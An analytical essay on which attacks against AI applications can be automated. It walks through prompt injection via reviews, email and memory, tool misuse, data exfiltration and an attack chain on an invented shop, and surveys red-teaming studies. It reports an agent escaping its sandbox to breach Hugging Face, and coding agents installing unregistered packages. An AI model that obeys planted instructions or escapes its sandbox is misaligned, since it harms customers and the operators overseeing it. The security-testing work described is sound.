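# Which attacks on AI applications can be automated and which still need human judgement

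## What an AI application is and how its security is tested

An AI application is a product built around a language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that sort email and agents that write code. Companies look for weaknesses in these products by red-teaming them, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft's AI red team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the growing number and scope of those products had made fully manual testing impractical. The team wrote software to help. Similar programs now compose attacks, send them and judge the outcome. People disagree about how far these programs can replace a human tester, and the answer varies with the kind of attack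 and the stage of the test.

### The parts of an AI application

The model is only one component of an AI application. Before the model receives anything from a user, the application gives it the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), which describe in ordinary prose what the product is for and what it should refuse. The application may also fetch documents, web pages or emails relevant to the user's question. Some applications have a memory, which stores notes from one conversation for use in later ones. User accounts identify who is asking and determine what that person may see or do.

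The application also has tools, which are functions the model can call, such as searching email, issuing a refund or running code. A language model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request that names the tool and its arguments, and ordinary code carries out the request. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant where a parcel is. The application joins the developer's instructions and the question into one text and passes it to the model. The model responds with a request to look up order 5127. The code runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model processes the whole text again and either writes an answer or requests another tool. Long tasks repeat this loop many times.

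The tool boundary is the point where the model's request becomes a real action. Code there can check whether this user may take this action on this order, and can refuse. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security consultancy NVISO, describes a small chatbot that deliberately lacked such a check. It had three tools (weather, document retrieval and email) and two users. A short text before each message listed the current user's permissions, but no code enforced them. An ordinary user asked for a file of contract rates, gave a plausible reason, and got what the chatbot presented as the contents. *AI security testing*, guidance from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, treats controls of this kind as no protection against planted instructions if they exist only in the system prompt.

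### Why instructions and data arrive in one stream

The model receives all its input, including the developer's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's product review, as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. Language models allow no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

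Developers do label the parts of the sequence, with role tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag a passage carried. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in which every line was tagged as user text, including lines of the model's own earlier reasoning. The classifier still gave the reasoning lines an average probability of 85 percent of being the model's reasoning and 2 percent of being the user's words, so the style of the text had affected the model's internal activity more than the tag had. This case study covered one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues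 found the same pattern in others, and the degree of confusion predicted which planted instructions would succeed.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state the problem as a theorem. It concerns the best possible guesser, which sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from the developer or from outside. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They certainly overlap at the model's input, since words like "you" and "should" occur in both kinds of text and the model turns each into the same numbers wherever it came from. Deeper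 in the model, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. This assumption is the argument's weak point, though the experiments of Ye and colleagues give it some support.

The theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee and doesn't estimate how often an attack will work. It also doesn't apply to applications in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. A check at the tool boundary can therefore block an action even when the model has followed the wrong instructions, so a tester has reason to examine the model and the check separately.

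### An invented shop

An online shop might have an AI assistant that reads product reviews and customer email, looks up orders, pays refunds and sends messages. The assistant has eight tools and keeps a short note on each customer between conversations.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_reviews` | fetches the public reviews of a product |
| `read_email` | opens messages that customers have sent to the shop |
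| `find_order` | returns an order's contents, price, address and status |
| `get_profile` | returns a customer's contact details and past orders |
| `change_address` | changes where an unshipped order will go |
| `issue_refund` | pays money back to the card used for an order |
| `create_voucher` | makes a discount code |
| `send_message` | sends an email to any address |

Three kinds of people use the assistant. Customers may ask about their own orders, support clerks may look up any customer, and managers may also approve large refunds. The shop has four business rules, a business rule being a limit set by the organisation and not by the software:

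1. An order gets at most one refund.
2. A refund above $100 needs a manager's approval.
3. Only the customer who placed an order, and the shop's staff, may learn its details.
4. A late delivery earns a $15 voucher, but only if the customer keeps the order.

The developers wrote all four into the assistant's instructions and put none of them into the code of the tools.

### Five kinds of attack

A customer gives someone else's order number and asks to change the delivery address. The model calls `change_address`, the code doesn't check whose order it is, and the parcel goes to the wrong address. This is tool misuse, in which the application makes a call the user had no right to make, or makes a call with arguments it should have refused. Testers of ordinary web software call the same flaw broken object-level authorisation.

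In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the assistant will later read, rather than sending them to the assistant directly. For example, a rival seller posts a review of a kettle that includes a sentence telling AI assistants to describe the kettle as recalled. When a shopper later asks what the reviews are like, the assistant fetches them, and the model follows the planted sentence as if the shopper had written it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on the researchers' own test applications. The paper describes how an attacker can leave the text on a web page for an application to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer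 one from elsewhere.

Data exfiltration means getting data out to someone who should not have it. A customer of the shop could do this simply by asking about "my order", giving a neighbour's order number, and reading the neighbour's address in the reply.

Breaking a business rule may need even less. A customer whose parcel came late asks for the $15 voucher and gets it. The next day, the same customer returns the order for a full refund. Both tools worked as intended, and the customer was entitled to ask for the voucher and the refund, but together the two requests break rule 4. Testers call it a business-logic flaw when functions that each work as built together break a rule.

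An attack chain uses several weaknesses in sequence, where no single step does the harm alone. Say a stranger emails the shop, and the email contains an instruction that ends up in the assistant's note on that customer. A week later, a clerk asks the assistant to deal with the customer's complaint. The model reads the note, opens other customers' profiles and emails them to an outside address. It can open the profiles because a clerk is logged in. The assistant reads mail, keeps notes, opens profiles for clerks and sends messages every day. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a chain of this sort that Microsoft's testers carried out on a real product. The testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

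The five names overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Injection describes how the attacker gets in, exfiltration the outcome, a chain the structure, tool misuse the action taken, and a rule violation the limit broken. The email attack on the shop fits all five. Researchers also classify attacks differently. Greshake and colleagues sorted them by the threat they pose, such as fraud or data theft, while Damianakis and Psounis (2026), whose program *AUTOPI* generates injections automatically, sorted them by how the attacker constructs the text, whatever its route or purpose. Two studies of "prompt injection" may therefore be counting different things.

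### Where the attacks stand in the OWASP list

Many security teams take their list of risks from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition came out in August (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is first, as it has been in every edition since 2023. Sensitive information disclosure, which covers most exfiltration, is second. Excessive agency, the risk from giving a model powerful tools and broad permissions, has risen from sixth to third and is the closest entry to tool misuse. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, notes that this entry also refers to a separate OWASP list for agents, first published in December 2025. Neither attack chains nor broken business rules have their own entry. A chain would fall under several entries, and the voucher trick doesn't clearly fit any of them, perhaps because a customer could use it on a human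 clerk just as well.

The ranking is based mostly on expert opinion, with a vote among practitioners counting for three-quarters of the weight and a new collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest. According to Invicti, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against it, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed or reported injections. The list is therefore a better guide to what to test for than to how often each problem occurs.

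### The steps of a test

A security test has roughly eight steps, though guides divide the work differently. Whether a machine can do the work may vary from step to step.

Someone has to set the scope of the test. At the shop, the owner has to decide which systems the testers may touch, whether they may use real customers' accounts, and what happens to money paid out in a fraudulent refund.

The testers then survey the target. OWASP advises them to list every tool, every data source and every place where outside text can enter. It also advises them to try the controls in normal use before attacking them. Otherwise they can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. A program can extract the list of tools from the code, but it won't find rules there that exist only in a staff handbook.

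Testers next choose their goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the ways it could happen. For the shop, the damage might be a stranger getting customers' addresses. One weakness that allows this is that `send_message` accepts any recipient, and the attacker could be anyone with an email account. Testers would need different goals for the same model in a different product. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records.

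Language models write many of the attacks. In NVISO's set-up, one model composed the attacks, the target answered, and another model graded the answers. OWASP suggests starting from a collection of known attacks and tailoring them to the application, which it describes as creative work that requires an understanding of the system. Planted text should enter the application the same way real content does. A tester of the shop would post the review through the public form, so that it goes through the same filters as any other review. The tester would also send forged calls directly to the tools, without going through the model, to see whether the tools reject them.

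Every attack needs a success check, a test of whether it worked (software testers call this a test oracle). A few lines of code can find a forbidden refund in the payment records. A misleading description of a kettle is harder to detect by rule, so a person or a judge model (a language model used as the success check) decides whether the attack worked.

Confirmation means repeating an apparent success and ruling out mistakes. NVISO's grader passed the chatbot on 93.33 percent of tests. A manual review then found one break that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66 percent. Those percentages are consistent with a run of only fifteen tests, so a single error changed the result by almost seven percentage points.

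The severity of a confirmed finding depends on the business. OWASP gives the example of a user who gets a chatbot to quote a price, where the harm depends largely on whether the quote is legally binding on the company. OWASP also warns against dismissing a serious outcome because it rarely occurred in testing.

Finally, the report should give the steps to reproduce each finding and how often it recurs, because the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. OWASP also recommends listing in the report what was not tested, and retesting once the developers have fixed the problems.

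### Success rates, fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of scenarios or of attempts in which the attack worked. The two shares can differ widely. If each attempt at a forbidden refund has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding, the rate per attempt is 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and in 100 attempts it is above 99 percent. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which share it reports and how many attempts the attacker had.

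Whether the attacker adapts matters just as much. A static test set is a list of known attacks that the tester replays unchanged. It takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it is useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, changes the attack after seeing how the target responds. When NVISO switched to a strategy that reworked its prompts over repeated tries, the share of tests that its chatbot passed fell from about 87 to 73 percent. Damianakis and Psounis cite a much larger difference in an evaluation of twelve defences. Attackers' success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of them, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

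However, adaptive tests often give the attacker advantages that are rare in practice. The program that Damianakis and Psounis built receives the user's task, gets feedback on whether each attempt worked, and can try again. An outsider who plants text in a review seldom has these advantages and risks discovery with each failure. Such tests show what a determined attacker might achieve under good conditions, but they do not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

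A high success rate can also come from repeating one trick that works. Coverage counts how many different kinds of attack, tools or paths a test has tried or broken, and it can rise while the success rate falls. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of ASPIRE, another automated tester. It succeeded 45.5 percent of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities when it concentrated on attacks that had already worked, compared with 40 percent and 81 vulnerabilities when it concentrated on exploring.

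## The case for automating most attacks

One reason to automate attacks is that the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so testers have to repeat it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that repeated attempts may measure the risk more realistically. In a later post about a red-teaming competition, CAISI describes "the enormous space of possible natural language attacks" and calls security evaluation a moving target.

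Others conclude from this that machines should do the testing, though CAISI doesn't. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual work as slow, expensive and hard to scale, and presents automation as the remedy. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, go further and write of "complexity that manual workflows simply cannot scale to meet". They work for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing software, so they have an interest in reaching this conclusion. They argue for automating the work of composing, sending and repeating attacks, but even they leave people to decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept.

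### The arithmetic of repetition

If an attack works on 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a tester needs about 150 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. As a rule of thumb, the number of tries needed is 3 divided by the success rate, so an attack that works once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000. If 150 tries all fail, the tester can be fairly confident only that the attack works less than 2 percent of the time.

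If a person needs two minutes to send an attack to the shop's assistant, read the reply and check the payment records, 150 tries take five hours. The shop has eight tools, three kinds of user and five kinds of attack to test. Testing every combination 150 times would take 18,000 tries and 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. Dheekonda and colleagues ran 7,727 trials against one of Meta's models in about three hours, or about 43 a minute. At that speed, a program would finish the 18,000 tries in about seven hours. Their target was a bare chat model, and an assistant that calls tools would respond more slowly, but the program would still be much faster than a person.

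The difference recurs with every model update. If the shop's supplier changes the model four times a year, a full manual retest each time takes sixty weeks of work a year. The tester can't save time by just replaying old attacks. In CAISI's tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack hijacked the model in 11 percent of scenarios, and attacks written specifically for it raised that to 81 percent. People wrote those new attacks, in a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute, so the result is evidence for using fresh attacks but not for automating them. Old results can also overstate the risk from a new model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the security firm Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus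 5.

A large enough crowd can also repeat attacks at scale. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a public contest in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in a month and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes totaled $171,800, less than ten cents an attempt. But few companies could arrange such a contest for an unreleased product, and none could hold one after every update.

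The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close, but more than 99 percent for a hundred. CAISI found a similar gap when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, while the formula would give almost 100 percent.

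The likely reason is that the average combines very different scenarios. If an attack works 4 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and never works in the other half, its average success rate is 2 percent, but 150 tries will break only half of the scenarios. VentureBeat reported an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, in which an attack on a coding set-up failed all 200 times. Repetition is therefore a good way to find attacks that sometimes work. Where the known attacks never work, the tester needs a new one, and the case for automation depends on whether programs can produce it.

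### The Crucible study

The largest direct comparison of people and programs comes from Crucible, a free website where Dreadnode hosts hacking challenges. In each challenge, a language model guards a secret string (a "flag"), and the visitor tries to extract it by typing in a chat window or writing a program that sends the messages. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 such challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the targets were models with modest abilities even for that time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

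Only 1.97 percent of the messages succeeded, almost exactly the rate in the worked example. But users often kept trying, and in 48.8 percent of cases a user who attempted a challenge eventually solved it.

Nobody had recorded which users were running a program, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it. They divided the log into sessions, each containing one user's messages to one challenge with gaps of at most five minutes. A session with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in any minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. For the rest, they trained a classifier on features such as volume, regularity of timing and number of IP addresses, then had two language models review the suspicious sessions. If either model flagged a session as automated, it counted as automated. That gave 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, but one of the models had flagged 881 by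 itself, so the published numbers don't quite fit the stated rule. A user who had both automated and manual sessions on the same challenge counted as hybrid.

Users solved the challenge in 47.6 percent of the purely manual cases, 63.1 percent of the 187 hybrid cases and 76.9 percent of the 160 purely automated cases. The headline figure of 69.5 percent for automation combines the hybrid and purely automated cases. Each case covers one user's attempts at one challenge, with no limit on how many.

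In one automated session, a program kept trying long after a person would probably have given up. It was attacking a chatbot connected to a film database with a hidden table, and its first 613 query variations failed. On the 614th attempt it misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot refused the request but printed the table's contents in the same reply. In a manual session on another challenge, a person took twelve messages to think of asking for a riddle's answer, which was the secret.

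The times are harder to interpret. The median successful solution took 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, but their own medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. The comparison is close to circular, because any solution that took ten messages or fewer counted as manual, and people seldom write a program for something they can solve in five minutes. The text also gives a manual solving time for the film database, but the results table records no manual solution to it.

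Manual work matched or beat automation on five challenges:

| Challenge | Task | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Users who automated (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | draw out knowledge the model protects | 33% | 27% | 17 |
| librarian | reach protected data in a database | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| squeeze2 | get out a secret despite a cap on reply length | 57% | 50% | 6 |
| squeeze3 | a harder version of the same | 9% | 0% | 2 |
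| whatistheflag3 | get a secret out of the model's instructions | 51% | 50% | 13 |

Mulla and colleagues suggest that manual work still does well on challenges that call for creative reasoning. The table can't establish this because only two, four or six people used automation on each of those challenges. Automation's largest advantages are uncertain for the same reason. On one challenge, the success rate was 75 percent with automation and 8 percent by hand, but only about four people automated.

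The overall gap is more robust, but it doesn't cleanly measure what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and those who wrote attack programs were probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The classification also confounds method with persistence, since anyone who sent three messages and left counts as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the entire dataset. Automated sessions were still clearly much longer, so the study compares many attempts with few as much as it compares programs with people. A defender of automation could reply that programs are useful because they can make many attempts.

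A more important limit for AI applications is that every challenge had a goal set by someone else and an answer that a machine could check immediately. At the invented shop, a program could similarly detect a forbidden refund, but not a misleading description of a kettle.

Only about 5 percent of the user-and-challenge pairs involved automation, which Mulla and colleagues see as an untapped opportunity. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 professional red-teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

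### Taking the person out

The automated sessions on Crucible still involved a person, who wrote or at least ran the program. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), also from Dreadnode, tested language models working without that person. Twelve models got the same starting notes as human visitors and attacked 70 Crucible challenges by writing and running their own code. Each run allowed up to 100 steps, and nearly all the models had ten runs per challenge. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9 percent of its runs.

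Failed runs were cheap. They used an average of 49,200 tokens each, so 150 of them would cost about $37 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Dawson and colleagues also claim that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges, but this is much less convincing. The human times reach more than 2,000 hours for a single challenge. As in the earlier study, they are almost certainly calendar time, which includes nights, weekends and weeks away from the problem.

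No model solved either of the two challenges with a database behind the chatbot, or either of the two that required manipulating an agent into running system commands. These look more like real applications than a chatbot with a password does. But the scores are from mid-2025, and by July 2026 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) was describing models that had outpaced staged hacking challenges in general. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

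A program can also add to its own stock of attacks. The one in *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four attacks devised by people. A language model then searches an academic database for recent papers on breaking models, scores them for novelty and promise, and proposes new attacks, some taken directly from a paper and some combining ideas from several. The program turns each proposal into code, tests it on a small set of harmful requests, and revises it if it succeeds less than 30 percent of the time. It adds the attacks that pass to its library and records which ones work, alone and in combination.

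AutoRedTeamer added eight machine-proposed attacks to a library of human-written ones. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the full library succeeded on 82 percent of test requests, the machine-proposed attacks alone on 78 percent, and the human-written ones alone on 75 percent. That is a good result for the machine-proposed attacks, although there were twice as many of them and many of the ideas came from papers written by people. The test also covered only harmful text from a model without tools or private data. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full library succeeded only 28 percent of the time.

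Later systems have improved on the method without removing this dependence. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes a program that keeps a written record of which tools and strategies worked and updates it as it gains experience. It beat the best single attack tool in every setting tried, but its performance depended on the strength and variety of the tools it started with. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, got better results by dividing the work so that the target explains why an attack on it failed and a separate model writes the next one. This set-up succeeded 63.2 percent of the time on simulated business tasks, well above the alternatives they tried.

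### Whether a human lead can last

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that humans still consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models. Supporters of automation regard any such lead as temporary, because the attacking programs run on language models and improve along with them. OpenAI now makes this argument about its own testing. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, a process they call a "self-improvement flywheel".

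In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how attack success varies with the capabilities of the attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, then tested them in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four methods modelled on human persuasion to obtain harmful content, with up to 25 attempts per request. Success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

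The fitted curve uses the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches a proportion p onto an unlimited scale. If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, then

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

The formula gives a success rate of 31 percent when attacker and target have equal scores. Panfilov and colleagues assign a human tester a score of 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.95, the human's predicted success rate is 11 percent, and it is lower against stronger targets. They conclude that human red-teaming will lose its effectiveness as models surpass people.

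No human took part in the experiment, so the forecast assumes that an exam score measures what makes a person good at attacking models, and that four scripted methods represent everything a person might try. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, noting that people reuse tricks they learned on earlier tasks. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, so a developer's safety training can matter more than a model's general ability. The curve applies to any attacker that stays the same, including last year's testing program, so a company that relies on automation would have to keep upgrading its attacker. A human tester with access to the latest model wouldn't stay the same either.

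## The case for human testers

In each of the experiments on automated attackers, a person wrote the program's goal, such as a secret to extract. Supporters of human testing accept that machines search well once they have a goal, but they think the hard part is deciding what to look for in the first place. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this one of the most crucial questions in red-teaming and says automation frameworks can't help with it.

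Suppose the owner of the invented shop gives a program the four business rules and tells it to break them. All 18,000 of its attempts fail. Then a stranger's email gets the assistant to send customers a link to a fake payment page, from the shop's own address. None of the four rules forbids this, so the program never tried it, and a success check that looked only for forbidden refunds, vouchers and disclosures wouldn't have registered it. If the owner's list covers 80 percent of the goals that could do serious harm, even a perfect search will miss the other 20 percent.

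The owner could ask a language model to extend the list, and a current model might well suggest fake payment pages. So the case for human testers depends on what people can do that models still can't.

### Microsoft's account of 100 products

The fullest account from people who hold this view is the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft. It covers more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. At first the team mostly tested conventional security, but it increasingly looked for harmful content as well. One of its eight lessons is that the human element is crucial, and the report warns against using automation to take people out of the process. It describes five cases in detail:

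| Target | What the testers did | Problem they were probing |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads images | put written instructions on top of a picture | the model often complied with requests that it refused as plain text |
| A leading language model | got it to play a scammer and connected it to speech software | a criminal could automate spoken scams |
| A chatbot | played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one | bad replies could harm a user's mental health |
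| An image generator | requested each scene 50 times without stating anyone's gender, then labelled the pictures by hand | the pictures could reinforce stereotypes |
| A video-processing service | scanned its components and uploaded a specially made file | an outdated component could give an attacker access to internal systems |

Only the last of these is an attack on an application's security in the usual sense. It is also the one a machine could most easily have found, since it began with a scan and ended with a known type of flaw in old software. The other four concern the text or images a model produces. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security flaws differ from such cases because they are usually reproducible and their severity is straightforward to assess. Much of their evidence for human judgement is therefore about harmful content, and it applies less to failures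 such as a forbidden refund. The attack chain they carried out on a real product is better evidence for human judgement in security testing, since testers wrote the injections by hand and had to understand how the parts of the system fitted together.

Another lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated attacks are gradient-based, which means they use a model's internal numbers to calculate which small changes to the input would make a desired output more likely. They take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a phishing detector. The criminals behind the pages had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

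This is a good argument against one resource-intensive kind of automation, but it doesn't show that people are better than programs in general. A language model can also write a plain, persuasive request, and simple attacks may be the easiest to automate.

The report is also a practitioners' account, with no control group in which software alone attacked the same products. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count how many findings came from people and how many from software. Their testers relied heavily on PyRIT, the team's own automation software, so the report describes what people achieved with tools and can't establish what people or software would have found alone.

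*Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from the security vendor Adversa AI, lists a Microsoft post about the company's External Red Team Alliance, a coordinated programme of external testing. The programme suggests that Microsoft still sees value in outside testers, but it is not evidence that they find things automated tools miss.

### Four meanings of human judgement

"Human judgement" can mean choosing a goal nobody listed, noticing that odd behaviour is useful to an attacker, knowing the setting a product is used in, or weighing harm. Models could acquire one of these abilities without the others.

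Choosing a goal seems hard to automate because a program needs to be given one. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms people have already thought of. Their scam test began with the concern that newer models might be more persuasive than existing chatbots. The team had to raise that concern and work out how a criminal could use a more persuasive model before there was anything to measure.

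Models have probably learned enough from writing about fraud and hacking to suggest a thousand goals at almost no cost, but at 150 attempts per goal somebody still has to pick the ones worth testing. AutoRedTeamer, the program that takes ideas from recent papers, looked for new methods of getting harmful text out of a model, not for new kinds of harm. However, people need to discover a goal only once. For example, memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory, is listed in the Microsoft red team's taxonomy of AI agent failures (Microsoft, 2026) and in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Any testing program can now take the goal from that catalogue, so people could go on finding new goals while doing less and less of the testing.

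Noticing is different because it happens during a test, often while the tester is looking for something else. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer, "As you asked in your email last week, I'll keep replies short." A program checking for forbidden refunds would record another failed attack, but an alert person would realise that incoming email can change the assistant's notes, which is the first step of an attack chain.

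In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier describes how researchers found files that referred to software packages with unregistered names. An attacker could register such a name, though it looks like a harmless mistake. The researchers registered a handful and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. The records showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations. It is unclear whether a person or a program first spotted the unregistered names.

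Open-ended exploration gives people more chances to notice such things. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with live agents that had email, chat accounts and unrestricted use of a computer's command line. They impersonated the agents' owners, planted instructions and tried social engineering. Bau Lab (2026) reports ten security vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved safely. The study shows that people can find varied problems quickly without a fixed list, but no program explored the same agents for comparison. People also beat automated search in a competition on planted instructions, but the organisers had set the goals.

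Defenders of automation can answer that a model can read all 18,000 transcripts and flag anything strange, which no person has time to do. Once someone has understood a weakness, a short script can often look for it everywhere. Models may also be learning to find weaknesses on their own. Adversa AI lists an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and breached the AI company Hugging Face over more than 17,000 logged actions. To do that, the agent had to exploit at least one weakness, although it may have had a good deal of direction.

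Knowledge of the setting seems to be the ability least tied to being human. If the shop's managers approve every large refund on busy afternoons, the approval rule is weaker than it looks, and the code wouldn't show that. But an outside tester hired for a week wouldn't know it either, and a model given the staff handbook and a year of complaints might have more information about the shop than the tester does. Insiders have the advantage for as long as what they know stays unwritten, as some business rules do.

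Weighing harm means deciding whether an outcome is bad and how bad. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models worked well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team turned to experts. They also argue that only people can assess how a reply might affect someone in distress, and they were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such cases. Their finding about judge models dates from January 2025, and models have since become much better in both medicine and cybersecurity.

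CSET describes a larger exercise in manual judging at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants tried to make a single model violate its model card, the document that describes how it is supposed to behave. They had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad results, and testing software made the repetition less tedious. A team of judges spent the weekend assessing every report by hand. The organisers counted only significant violations, and CSET notes that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective and uncertain.

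The judges' workload reflects how the organisers designed the event, and CSET reports no comparison with a judge model, so the event doesn't show how much of this testing can be automated. A model that agreed with the judges as often as they agreed with one another could have done most of their work. Whoever is responsible for the product would still have to decide how much risk the developer should accept, though better predictions of harm would inform that decision.

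### Four disclosures in July 2026

Reports of flaws in real products offer another kind of evidence, because they don't come from staged contests between people and programs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July. They concerned a browser assistant, an agent's memory, a cheap backdoor in a downloadable model, and connectors, which link an assistant to other companies' services.

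The browser assistant was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited web pages to starting nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. The assistant starts a task when the user clicks a particular button. According to The Hacker News (2026), the assistant did not check whether the click came from a person or a script, so another browser extension with access to Anthropic's site could forge the click. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently. Manifold Security, the firm that reported the flaw, rated its severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

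TechRadar (2026) credits the discovery to a researcher, Ax Sharma, so a person was involved. Sharma could have read the code unaided or used a scanner, and The Hacker News doesn't report which. The flaw was in the extension and appeared with all three Claude models that Manifold tried. A program that only sends prompts to a model would have missed it, but one that looks for missing checks in code might have found it. CSET similarly distinguishes testing a model through prompts from attacking the software around it, and notes that neither can substitute for the other.

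Manifold and Anthropic also disagreed about a second weakness, a setting in the assistant's internal address that switched off its permission checks. Only the extension itself could use the setting, so Anthropic closed the report as informative. Manifold wanted the setting removed in case another flaw exposed it. The two groups of experts had the same facts but weighed the harm differently, so agreement with human judgement would be an uncertain standard for a machine.

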